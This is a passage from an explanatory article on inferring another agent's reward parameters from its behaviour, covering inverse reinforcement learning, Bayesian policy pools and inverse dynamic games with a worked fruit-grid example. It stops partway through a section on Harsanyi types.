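# Inferring another agent's reward parameters from its behaviour: reward estimation, policy pools, policy representations and meta-learning

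## Acting with an agent whose reward is unknown

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with predicting other agents, meaning the programs, robots or people that share an environment with the system being designed. For example, a driverless car has to anticipate other drivers, a poker program its opponents, and a virtual assistant its user. Much of the early work concerned chess and similar games, so many researchers still say "opponent modelling" even when the other agent is a partner. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, style of play or current goal.

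The idea goes back to early game theory. In fictitious play, dating from 1951, each player models the other by how often it has chosen each action in the past. By the late 1960s game theorists were studying players who hold beliefs about one another's hidden characteristics.

An agent meant to help someone may be unable to observe whether it is helping. *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) considers this problem for virtual assistants. During development, the designers can measure reward, a numerical score for how well things are going. After release, the assistant no longer receives that score, because collecting it would be difficult, expensive or disruptive, so it has to rely on what it sees the user do.

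### Two agents and two kinds of fruit

A small game from the same paper is the running example. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid. One cell holds an unlimited supply of one kind of fruit, and another cell holds an unlimited supply of a second kind. The designer controls the behaviour of the *ego agent*, which has to model its partner, the *other agent*. The *reward parameters* θ = (θ₁, θ₂) determine what the other agent wants. They are the values it puts on the two kinds of fruit, each between −1 and +1. With θ = (+1, −1), it wants the first kind and wants to avoid the second.

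The ego agent should help by collecting fruit that the other agent values. Its score is the value of the collected fruit to the other agent, minus 5 each time the two agents share a cell and minus 2 each time they are in neighbouring cells. On each turn, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. The chosen action works 80% of the time; otherwise the agent lands in a random neighbouring cell. During the game, the ego agent sees every position and move, but not θ or its score.

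This setting is forgiving because the other agent plans as though it were alone on the grid, its preferences never change, and it hides nothing. Albrecht and Stone classify modelling methods by such assumptions: whether the other agent's choices are partly random, whether its behaviour can change, whether the modeller knows which factors drive its decisions, whether the agents' goals agree, and how much of the environment is visible.

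### The basic definitions

The grid is a *Markov game*, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, and one reward function per agent. Here a state s is the pair of the agents' positions, so there are 25 × 25 = 625 states. The ego agent's action a and the other agent's action b form a joint action (a, b). The transition function T(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability that this joint action leads from s to the next state s′.

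A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Write π(a | s) for the ego agent's policy and μ_θ(b | s) for the policy of another agent with parameters θ. The *discounted return* adds up the rewards over time and gives later ones less weight:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Ghosh and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a fruit collected a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of a fruit collected now, and earning one point per step forever is worth 100. Let J_θ(π) be the average return that policy π earns alongside an agent with parameters θ. The *best response* is the policy π that maximises J_θ(π). With θ = (+1, +0.5), the other agent will spend most of its time at the first fruit, so a good strategy for the ego agent is to collect the second and stay out of the other agent's way.

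A *type* is a complete hypothesis about how the other agent behaves. Each value of θ gives a type, but a type can also be a rule that isn't derived from a reward, such as "walks round the edge of the grid". The ego agent's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each type given the moves it has seen, P(type | moves so far). This belief is called the prior before any observation and the posterior afterwards. For example, an ego agent might start by giving (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) equal probability, then raise the probability of (+1, −1) as the other agent walks to the first fruit.

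To get from a reward to a type one needs some assumption about how well the other agent pursues its reward. The usual choice is the *noisily optimal policy*, also called a soft Bellman policy:

μ_θ(b | s) is proportional to exp(Q_θ(s, b)),

where Q_θ(s, b) is the long-run value to the other agent of taking action b in state s. Better actions are more frequent, but mistakes happen. If a step towards the first fruit is worth one point more than a step towards the second, the agent takes it about 2.7 times as often.

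Finally, the *KL divergence* measures how fast observations tell one probability distribution from another. For distributions p and q over actions it is

KL(p; q) = Σ p(b) log [p(b) / q(b)].

Suppose the other agent can only go left or right in some cell. One type goes left 73% of the time and another 27%. The divergence is then about 0.46, which is how much each observed choice adds, on average, to the log odds in favour of the true type. Ten choices would typically turn even odds into about 100 to 1. Two types that act identically have a divergence of zero, so observing the agent's choices cannot tell them apart.

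### Why the other agent matters twice

The other agent's policy affects the ego agent's problem in the first place because it changes how the world moves. Averaging over what the other agent might do gives the transitions as the ego agent experiences them:

T_θ(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ_θ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over b.

One partner might have θ = (+1, +0.5) and another θ = (+0.5, +1). Both kinds of fruit are worth having in either case, but the two partners will be standing on different kinds, and the penalty for a collision is ten times the value of the less valued fruit. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this dependence on other agents' behaviour is general in Markov games. Transitions and rewards both depend on everyone's actions, so when one agent changes its policy, the others in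 effect face a new environment.

When the ego agent is helping its partner, its own reward function also depends on θ. Partners with rewards (+1, +0.5) and (+1, −1) both head for the first fruit and would look much the same on most turns. But the ego agent should collect the second fruit for the partner who values it at +0.5 and leave it alone for the one who values it at −1, so it could predict every step correctly and still do harm. In poker, by contrast, a player knows what its own chips are worth and needs the opponent's aims only to predict the opponent's play.

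A single cautious policy for every partner can earn much less than one that knows the partner's reward. Suppose the partner has either θ = (+1, −1) or θ = (−1, +1), and ignore travel, slips, collisions and any hint in the partner's present position. A fixed policy, which ignores the partner's past moves, spends a share p of its steps at the first fruit and a share q at the second. It earns p − q per step with one partner and q − p with the other, so the most it can guarantee is zero, by visiting both fruits equally or visiting neither. An ego agent that knew θ would earn 1 per step, or 100 in total. If the fruit were worth ten times as much, the gap would be ten times as wide, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that in general it has no upper limit. The fixed policies in their experiment also avoided both fruits, even with partners who valued them.

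### Next action, whole policy, or reward

Opponent modelling can refer to several kinds of inference about another agent. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the term both for forecasting a robot's position one time step ahead and for judging whether a team will play aggressively in the second half.

The least ambitious prediction is the other agent's next action. Knowing that the other agent is about to step left is enough to avoid bumping into it, but not enough to plan a route across the grid. To plan a route, the ego agent needs the other agent's whole policy, including what that agent would do in states it has not yet visited. The ego agent can then simulate the game many steps ahead and look for a best response.

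The other agent's policy may come from a reward. Given θ and the assumption of noisy optimality, we can calculate the policy, which gives the probabilities of the next action. Inferring the reward from the policy is less certain, since several rewards can produce the same behaviour. But the reward has two uses that a policy lacks. First, it carries over to new circumstances. If someone moved the fruit to different cells, we could still use θ to predict where the other agent goes, while a record of which way it used to turn would help little. Albrecht and Stone similarly note that observed actions are hard to generalise while the agent's preferences remain unknown. Second, when the ego agent's job is to help, it should pursue the other agent's reward.

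How much an ego agent needs to know about other agents seems to depend on the task. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) trained separate networks to predict the opponents' next actions, the opponents' current observations, a future state of the game, and the ego agent's own future rewards. Each target, used alone, did poorly in at least one of four games: simplified poker, a predator-and-prey chase, a foraging game and simulated football. In poker, where a hidden card matters most, the system that combined the targets relied mainly on the opponent's observations and on future states. In two of the other games it relied most on the ego agent's future rewards. However, the ego agent received its own reward throughout training, and none of the networks tried to infer the opponents' reward functions. The results are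 therefore much more relevant to predicting how a game will unfold than to working out whose reward, or what reward, the ego agent should pursue.

### Four approaches

The ego agent can estimate the other agent's reward parameters θ with inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the other agent is noisily optimal for some θ and searches for the θ that best explains that agent's moves. It then acts on this estimate, ideally by playing a best response.

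The designer can store a *policy pool*, a finite set of candidate policies for the other agent. The ego agent updates its belief over these candidates by Bayes' rule as it observes the other agent's actions. A candidate can be anything that assigns probabilities to actions, whether or not it was derived from a reward function.

A neural network turns a stretch of an agent's behaviour into a policy embedding, a short vector of numbers that summarises how the agent acts. The ego agent's policy takes this vector as an extra input, so a single policy can respond differently to different partners.

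In meta-learning, designers train a network across many other agents so that it needs little data to adapt to a new one. The network learns how to draw conclusions from observations, whereas in the other approaches the designer specifies much of that procedure.

Ghosh and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning because they considered it particularly suitable when θ is exactly the reward the other agent used to compute its policy. This is true by construction in the fruit grid. They named policy pools, compact policy representations and meta-learning as alternatives. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, mentioned only the first two. Ghosh and colleagues did not compare inverse reinforcement learning with the alternatives experimentally, so their results are not evidence that estimating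 the reward is the better method in other settings.

### How surveys divide the field

Older surveys draw the lines differently. Albrecht and Stone distinguish seven families of methods, with these main strengths and weaknesses:

| Family | What the model predicts | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Action probabilities, learned from observed actions | Can fit many kinds of behaviour | May need many observations |
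| Type-based reasoning | Action probabilities, from a set of known types | Adapts fast if the true type, or a similar one, is in the set | Wrong predictions if the set is wrong, and beliefs give no sign of it |
| Classification | A label or a number, such as "aggressive" | Many learning algorithms available | Hard to update during play |
| Plan recognition | The goal and, to some extent, future actions | Very useful for long-term planning | Plan libraries are tedious to write and may be incomplete |
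| Recursive reasoning | The next action, from "I think that you think" | Covers beliefs about beliefs | Heavy computation; assumes rationality |
| Graphical models | Action probabilities, from a diagram of the agent's decision process | Detailed picture of beliefs and preferences | Scales badly to long sequences of decisions |
| Group modelling | Joint actions, goals or plans of a team | Captures coordination | Highly complex |

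In the survey, policy pools belong under type-based reasoning. Reward estimation appears as "utility reconstruction", a subdivision of policy reconstruction, because most of that work estimated rewards in order to predict actions. Embeddings fit less well because the survey's "compact" models are mostly decision trees, finite automata and the like, which describe a single agent concisely but do not place different agents in a common space. Meta-learning has no category of its own. Papoudakis and colleagues, writing a year later about deep learning, give it a separate heading and treat learned representations as part of opponent modelling.

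*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) instead classifies algorithms by how they handle changes in the other agent. In order of increasing sophistication, the five categories are ignoring the changes, forgetting old data, responding to a fixed set of target opponents, learning models of opponents, and reasoning about opponents who are themselves reasoning.

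Nashed and Zilberstein divide methods for adversarial games into those that classify strategies, those that build a generative model of how agents pursue goals, and those that approximate the policy directly. They found that no approach is consistently the most accurate. They also complain that too few experiments test whether the ego agent's responses improve, rather than whether its predictions are accurate.

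## Estimating the reward parameters directly

In the fruit grid, the other agent's policy is a table of 125 probabilities, one for each of the five actions in each of the 25 cells. The reward parameters behind that table, θ, are just two numbers. To learn the table entry by entry, an ego agent would have to see the other agent in every cell, probably many times. But it can narrow down θ from a handful of moves starting in one corner, then use θ to calculate what the other agent would do in cells the other agent has never entered.

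The estimate is also easy to read. A designer who sees (+0.9, −0.8) can ask the user whether they dislike the second fruit, and correct the number if they don't. This check is harder to do with a hundred separate probabilities or the weights of a neural network.

There is some evidence that such parameters stay useful when a system's dynamics change. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) recovers cost parameters, which are rewards with the sign reversed, from the behaviour of several interacting agents. In experiments on real robots, these parameters carried over to systems whose dynamics were close to the original. Performance falls linearly as the dynamics move further away, so the result mainly supports reuse in similar systems.

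### From actions to a likelihood

Suppose the ego agent has watched the other agent choose actions b₁, b₂, …, bₙ in states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. For any candidate θ, the probability of those choices under the noisily optimal policy is

L(θ) = μ_θ(b₁ | s₁) · μ_θ(b₂ | s₂) · … · μ_θ(bₙ | sₙ).

The full probability of the episode would also include the slips and other chance events that led from one state to the next. These don't depend on θ, so they cancel when we compare candidates, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) prove in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. Taking logarithms gives

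log L(θ) = Σ [ Q_θ(sₜ, bₜ) − log Σ exp Q_θ(sₜ, b) ],

where the outer sum runs over the observed moves and the inner one over all the actions b available at the time. Each term compares the value of the action taken with the values of all the alternatives. A candidate θ fits well if the agent's choices would have been good ones for someone with that reward.

The values Q_θ come from two equations, which a computer applies over and over until the numbers settle:

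Q_θ(s, b) = R_θ(s, b) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, b) · V_θ(s′), summed over s′

V_θ(s) = log Σ exp Q_θ(s, b), summed over b.

Here s is only the other agent's cell, because in the fruit grid that agent plans as though it were alone. The second equation is a softened maximum. For two actions worth 2 and 0, it gives 2.13, whereas an ordinary maximum gives 2.

A one-step version of the game can be solved by hand. The other agent stands midway between the fruits, picks one, and the game ends. The value of each choice is then simply θ₁ or θ₂, and

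P(first fruit) = exp(θ₁) / [exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂))].

The probability p that the agent picks the first fruit is the logistic function of θ₁ − θ₂. It equals 50% when the agent values the fruits equally and rises towards 100% as θ₁ − θ₂ grows. Suppose the agent picks the first fruit 70 times out of 100. The log-likelihood is 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.7, so the best estimate of θ₁ − θ₂ is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The standard error is about 0.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.3. The choices depend only on the difference between θ₁ and θ₂, so the values (+0.85, 0) and (0, −0.85) for (θ₁, θ₂) fit equally well.

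### Maximum causal entropy

With many steps there is no such formula, and the usual approach is to adjust the parameters gradually to increase the likelihood. The best-known method of this kind is maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ghosh and colleagues used for their assistant. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey set out the underlying idea in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, deriving it without first assuming that the agent is noisily optimal.

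They start with a set of *features*, things the agent might care about. In the fruit grid, one feature is 1 whenever the agent stands on the first fruit and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for the second fruit. Watching the agent gives the feature counts, such as 70 visits to the first fruit and 30 to the second. Many policies would produce those counts. The principle is to choose the most random of these, so that the model contains no pattern that the data don't require. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the method to games with very large populations and calls this choice the "least biased explanation of the data".

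Randomness here means *causal entropy*, which *Reward Advancement* (2019) gives as a sum over time steps of how unpredictable the action is given the current state. "Causal" means that each action can depend only on what has happened so far. For example, an agent on the grid cannot know whether its next move will slip, so its choice of move cannot depend on whether it does.

In the one-step game, we want the p with the highest entropy subject to p = 0.7 for the first fruit and 1 − p = 0.3 for the second. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, call the multipliers θ₁ and θ₂, and maximise

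−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + θ₁(p − 0.7) + θ₂((1 − p) − 0.3).

Setting the slope with respect to p to zero gives log[p/(1 − p)] = θ₁ − θ₂, so p is again the logistic function of θ₁ − θ₂, and the multipliers act as rewards. The same holds over many steps, where the solution is the soft Bellman policy for a reward of θ₁ times the first feature plus θ₂ times the second. So the assumption of noisy optimality and the principle of maximum causal entropy lead to the same model.

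They also lead to a simple learning rule. Apart from luck in how the agent's moves turned out, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each θ is

observed feature count − predicted feature count.

The algorithm starts from a guess at θ, solves the two equations above to get a policy, and calculates how often an agent with that policy would visit each fruit. It raises θ₁ if the real agent visited the first fruit more often than predicted, and lowers θ₁ if the agent visited it less often. It stops when the predicted and actual counts match.

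In the example where the agent chooses the first fruit 70 times in 100, θ starts at (0, 0) and each step moves each parameter by a hundredth of its error. The first prediction is 50 visits to each fruit, so θ moves to (0.20, −0.20). That predicts about 60 visits to the first fruit, so θ moves to (0.30, −0.30), which predicts about 65. θ settles at (0.42, −0.42), and the difference between the two parameters is the 0.85 found before.

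The method has worked on large amounts of real behaviour. Ziebart's (2010) thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, applied it to drivers' route choices, using more than 100,000 miles of taxi journeys. Other tests covered pedestrians moving indoors and players of games that involve chance. These are prediction tasks, though. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so good predictions of their routes don't confirm the estimated parameters.

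### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The methods so far return a single θ. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a belief over all values of θ:

P(θ | moves so far) is proportional to P(θ) · L(θ).

Suppose that the difference θ₁ − θ₂ in the one-step game must be −1, 0 or +1, and that the ego agent initially assigns each value a probability of one third. If the other agent chooses the first fruit 7 times out of 10, the posterior probabilities are about 1%, 31% and 68% respectively. If it does so 70 times out of 100, the posterior probability of +1 is more than 99.9%. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.85 in both cases, so on its own it doesn't show that, after 10 choices, there is still a 31% chance that the agent has no preference between the fruits.

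For continuous parameters and long episodes, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so programs sample from it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling procedure. They also assume the observer doesn't know how noisy the agent is. In their model, the probability that the agent takes an action is proportional to exp(η · Q), where Q is the value of the action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards and η measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. The agent chooses at random when η = 0 and almost always takes the best action when η is large.

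The sampler draws a candidate reward function and η from the prior, then computes the resulting policy and the probability of the observed moves under that policy. If this probability is higher than for the current candidate, the sampler switches to the new one. If it is a quarter as high, the sampler switches with probability one quarter and otherwise keeps the current candidate for another round. Over many rounds, the share of rounds spent on each reward function approaches that function's posterior probability.

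An earlier version by Ramachandran and Amir gave each reward function a weight of exp(η · ΣQ), without dividing by the corresponding sum over alternative actions. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call this choice ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. Adding one point to the reward for every action raises the weight without making any choice more likely. When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tried the earlier method, the result depended mostly on the starting guess, which the sampler improved only slightly.

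An observer who allows for an agent's mistakes can do better than the agent. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's experiments, policies computed from the inferred preferences earned more reward than the agent's own policy, measured by the agent's true preferences. This is a strong argument for having an assistant estimate rewards, because an assistant that only imitated a clumsy user would copy the user's mistakes.

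### An assistant that infers and then responds

Ghosh and colleagues put an estimator of this kind inside an agent that has to act. The ego agent trains, with rewards, on partners whose θ comes from a known set. On each turn after deployment, it

1. looks at the current state s;
2. estimates θ from the partner's earlier moves;
3. chooses an action from a policy that takes both s and the estimate as inputs;
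4. records what the partner did.

The purpose of training is to produce the policy for the third step. Write ψ for this policy. Ideally, ψ should keep the following gap as small as possible for the partner with whom it does worst:

J_θ(best response to θ) − J_θ(ψ).

They tried two ways of building it. *AdaptPool* computes and stores the best response to each training value of θ. In deployment, it plays the response stored for the θ nearest to the current estimate. The pool therefore contains policies for the ego agent, not candidate policies for its partner. The experiments included a coarse pool, in which every possible θ was within a distance of 1 of a stored value, and a finer one, in which that distance was 0.25.

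*AdaptDQN* replaces the pool with one neural network. Its input is 52 numbers: 25 mark the ego agent's cell, 25 mark the partner's cell, and two are the components of θ. Three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units lead to five outputs, which estimate the values of the five actions. The ego agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. In each round of training, the program picks a θ at random from values spaced 0.25 apart, computes the best response and its action values exactly, and adjusts the network to reproduce them. Training took about 50 million iterations. The network can respond to values of θ between the training values, and it should scale better to problems where storing a separate policy for every θ would be impractical.

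Both versions use the same estimator, a sequential form of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It starts at θ = (0, 0) and takes one small gradient step at the end of each 500-step episode. So throughout the first episode, the ego agent behaves as though its partner were indifferent to both fruits.

The researchers tested partners with 441 values of θ, spaced 0.1 apart, for 1,000 episodes each, and averaged ten runs per value. They compared the adaptive agents with three baselines that ignore the partner's moves. The first plays the best response to a randomly chosen θ. The second is the fixed policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which was the best response to (0.1, −1). The third is the fixed policy that does best on average, which was the best response to (0, −0.1). The second and third are the policies that kept away from both fruits.

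AdaptPool and AdaptDQN both lost significantly less than any baseline in the worst case over all partners. As expected, the finer pool did better than the coarse one. The estimate of θ usually improved with more episodes, but for some partners it remained far from the true value, mainly where different parameters led to equivalent behaviour. Even with those partners, the adaptive agents did significantly better than the baselines.

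This is good evidence that adapting to a partner helps, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The estimator started with the layout, the discount factor and the exact form of the partner's decision rule, so it had to infer only two numbers. It also used a thousand episodes, or 500,000 observed moves, far more than most people would want to make before their assistant could estimate their preferences well.

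Another drawback is that the estimator passes on a single θ, so the policy receives (0, 0) both when the partner is known to be indifferent and when the ego agent has no idea what the partner wants. Ghosh and colleagues discuss the alternative of treating θ as a hidden part of the state and planning with a belief over it. Such an agent could hedge, or make a move just to see how its partner reacts. But finding the best plan is usually intractable, and Ghosh and colleagues separated inference from action partly because this allowed them to prove guarantees.

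### How much a wrong estimate can cost

Their main guarantee concerns an ego agent that plays the best response to an estimate θ̂ when the truth is θ. It depends on five quantities:

- ε is the largest possible distance between θ̂ and θ.
- α measures how fast the ego agent's reward changes as θ changes.
- β measures how fast the partner's policy changes with θ, in terms of KL divergence.
- I is the influence of the partner, meaning how much its choice of action can alter the probabilities of the next state. Ghosh and colleagues take it to lie between 0 and 1.
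- r_max is the largest reward available in one step, with rewards scaled so that the smallest is zero.

Then the return lost through the wrong estimate is at most

εα · r_max / (1 − γ) + I · √(2βε) · r_max / (1 − γ)².

The first part is the loss from pursuing a slightly wrong reward at every step. The second is the loss from mispredicting the partner's movements, and it is zero if the partner does not influence what happens next. It has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a wrong prediction can put the ego agent in a bad position, which affects all its later rewards. For AdaptPool, ε is the sum of the estimation error and the distance to the nearest stored θ. Ghosh and colleagues give no corresponding guarantee for AdaptDQN.

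Suppose α, β and r_max all equal 1, ε = 0.1, I = 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.5. The first part of the bound is then 0.2 and the second about 0.89, so the ego agent loses at most about 1.1 of a possible return of 2. The bound is loose, but it rules out complete failure.

At the fruit grid's discount factor of 0.99, the same constants give 10 for the first part and about 2,236 for the second. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound is uninformative. The second part would fall to 10 only if the estimate were within about two millionths of the true value. Even if the estimate were perfect, a pool that fine would need roughly half a trillion stored policies.

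The theorem establishes that the loss shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, which isn't true of a fixed policy. The adaptive agents' success in the fruit grid is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't explain. They did well even with some partners whose θ they had badly wrong, and in those cases the bound guarantees very little.

### When the other agent is reasoning too

The partner in the fruit grid ignores the ego agent, so its moves are easy to interpret. But a driver on a motorway may slow down because they like driving slowly or because they expect the car beside them to cut in. The observer needs to model what the driver expects others to do in order to infer the driver's reward.

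*Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) describes two common shortcuts. One is to treat the other road users as obstacles that follow their recorded movements, which reduces the problem to a single agent but means the others can't react. The other is to treat all road users as a single agent with a shared reward, which makes people look more altruistic and better coordinated than they are.

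Their own method gives each of two road users a separate reward and a noisily optimal policy that averages over what the other might do. Computing such policies exactly is intractable when positions and speeds are continuous, so the method approximates each reward by a quadratic function near the observed path and the motion by a linear one, then works backwards from the end of the path to get the policies. In simulations, the inferred rewards differed significantly from those they obtained by assuming perfect communication.

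People may also differ in how deeply they reason about one another's decisions. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) model this in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*. A level-0 driver pursues immediate reward and treats the other car as a stationary object. A level-1 driver gives a noisily optimal response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver responds to a level-1 driver, and so on. The observer knows neither the drivers' levels nor their rewards, and needs each to infer the other.

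The algorithm gets round this by alternating between estimating the driver's level and estimating the reward parameters. It computes the policy of a driver at each level under its current reward estimate, then applies Bayes' rule to the driver's actions to find how probable each level is. It then adjusts the reward parameters to make the observed actions more likely, weighting each level by its probability, and repeats the process.

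Tian and colleagues fitted the model to 30 real encounters in which one car had to merge into another's lane, and tested it on 15 more. The reward's components were progress, comfort and safety. The table compares their method with one in which everybody reasons at level 1 and one in which the researchers assign leader and follower roles in advance.

| Method | Correct on who yields | Average distance from the real path |
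|---|---|---|
| Reasoning levels inferred | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone at level 1 | 73% | 17.38 |
| Leader and follower assigned | 60% | 24.02 |

The estimated rewards are also plausible. Drivers who had to merge balanced all three components, while drivers who already had the lane put more weight on progress and comfort and left safety largely to the other driver. However, the test set is tiny. If each encounter counts once, the percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct out of 15, so a few different outcomes could change the comparison. The model also keeps each driver's level fixed, although the researchers noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the upper hand early in an encounter.

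*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) simulated pairs of people leaving a room by different doors without colliding. The simulated people reasoned at level 1 or level 2 and misjudged probabilities as psychologists have found real people do, treating unlikely events as more likely than they are and likely events as less likely. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm estimated the rewards, the reasoning levels and the degree of misjudgement together. Because the people were simulated, these estimates could be checked against the true values.

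The algorithm identified the level correctly 86% of the time for one agent and 92% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation between estimated and true rewards averaged 0.88, compared with 0.54 for a method that assumed neutral attitudes to risk and took the other agent's path as given. But the simulated agents followed exactly the model that the algorithm was fitting, so the result shows that the observer can separate these causes of behaviour if people follow that model, but not whether they do.

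### Dynamic games

Control engineers have studied the same problem under the name *inverse dynamic games*. In a dynamic game, several agents steer a shared system over time, and each tries to keep its own cost low. In the inverse problem, an observer infers the agents' costs from the resulting movements. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) states this as a maximum-likelihood problem in which the observations may be noisy, partial or missing, and the observer may be one of the agents. Most work assumes that the agents are in equilibrium, meaning that none could lower its cost by changing only its own behaviour.

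A moving car needs to update its estimate as it drives. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) cites a method by Le Cleac'h and colleagues that uses an unscented Kalman filter. The filter maintains a best guess at the other agents' cost parameters and a measure of its uncertainty. At each step it tries a few parameter values around the guess, predicts the movements each would produce, and shifts the guess towards the values whose predictions best match the observed movements. Unlike the estimator in the fruit grid, it doesn't have to wait until the end of an episode.

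Much of the recent work concerns games with linear motion, quadratic costs and random disturbances, because the mathematics is manageable. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) describes the whole set of costs that could produce a given equilibrium, including costs that change during the game. It also bounds the error from observing only a limited number of trajectories. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) estimates the size of the noise along with the costs, because human movement is noisy.

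*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* adds constraints, such as limits on where the agents may go. These complicate the inference because an agent may avoid a place because its cost function penalises being there or because a constraint forbids it. The method estimates both the cost functions and how strongly each constraint affects the agents' behaviour by solving quadratic programs, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

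This gives engineers faster and better understood algorithms than researchers have for games in general, but it requires strong assumptions. Assuming an equilibrium in which everyone knows everyone else's objectives is natural for robots from one manufacturer but harder to defend for strangers in traffic. A driver may give way because they wrongly believe the other driver is reckless, and an observer who assumes the first driver knows the other's true objectives will misread why they gave way. In level-2 inverse games, which are aimed at this problem, the observer also estimates what each agent believes about the others' objectives.

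### Separating self-interest from altruism

An agent's behaviour may also reflect what it wants for others. If the other agent keeps walking to the first fruit, it may like that fruit itself, or it may be collecting it for someone who does. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by giving each agent an intrinsic reward r and an altruism level λ. With two agents, the first one acts on

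R₁ = r₁ + λ₁ · r₂.

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 cares as much about the other's reward as about its own, and one with a negative λ is willing to give up some of its own reward to reduce the other's. In larger groups, the other members' average reward replaces r₂. The observer has to estimate r and λ for every agent, which is possible in principle if it sees each agent with sufficiently different groups of others.

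Their first method extends Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. For each candidate set of rewards and altruism levels, it computes an equilibrium in which every agent is noisily optimal given what the others do and then applies Bayes' rule to the observed actions. Computing so many equilibria is slow.

The second method avoids this by first sampling policies that would plausibly have produced the observed actions, without considering the agents' rewards. It then scores each candidate set of rewards by how close each agent's sampled policy is, as measured by KL divergence, to its noisily optimal response to the others under those rewards. This takes much less computation, and the agents don't have to be exactly in equilibrium.

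In random three-player games with 512 states, each method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps. The two new methods saw four agents in four different groups of three. The table also includes their results with a single group, and the results of two earlier methods that learn from only one group. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
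|---|---|---|
| Policies first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct Bayesian | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Inverse Q-learning | – | 0.855 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | – | 3.313 |

The direct method was slower than the other method but much better when there was only one group to learn from. It was less robust in four-player games, where its estimates got worse with more data. Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect that equilibria become harder to fit as datasets grow.

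Another experiment used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which three slightly antisocial chefs worked two at a time. The chefs were simulated agents that knew one another's preferences from the start. From 1,000 trajectories covering all three pairings, the policies-first method had an altruism error of 0.008 and an intrinsic-reward error of 0.016. When all the trajectories came from one pair, the errors rose to 0.076 and 0.225. The direct method needed too much computation to run. The kitchen has 3,420 states, which is about the largest size that was feasible without neural-network approximations.

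## Keeping a pool of candidate policies and weighing them by Bayes' rule

Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to the other agent's moves even if no reward produced them. Suppose the other agent in the fruit grid is a script that walks round the edge. No θ produces that behaviour, so even the best-fitting θ will predict it badly. A policy pool can include the script, alongside neural networks fitted to someone's past games and policies computed from a reward.

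A pool also shows how sure the ego agent is, because it keeps a probability for every candidate. If the prior matches how often the ego agent meets each type, these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the ego agent gives a type a 60% chance, that type is the right one about 60% of the time.

Pools can also be fast. If a pool contains a close match to the partner, the ego agent can often identify it within a few dozen moves, because it is choosing between complete policies instead of building one. The estimator that Ghosh and colleagues used, by comparison, took 500,000 moves from each partner. The chosen policy also predicts what the partner would do in cells it has never entered. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of pools, since Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can learn about as quickly when the other agent does have a reward.

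### From Harsanyi's types to a stored pool

The game theorist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967, for games in which some players know things that others don't. Each player has one of several possible types, drawn from a distribution that everyone knows, and the type fixes both what the player wants and how it plays. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, report that the controversial part at the time was the assumption that players know the true distribution. Their own ego agent doesn't know it, and they also drop the assumption that players are rational, partly because there is evidence that people aren't. In practice they treat a type as a black-box program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action. The program can learn, retaliate or change its habits over time.

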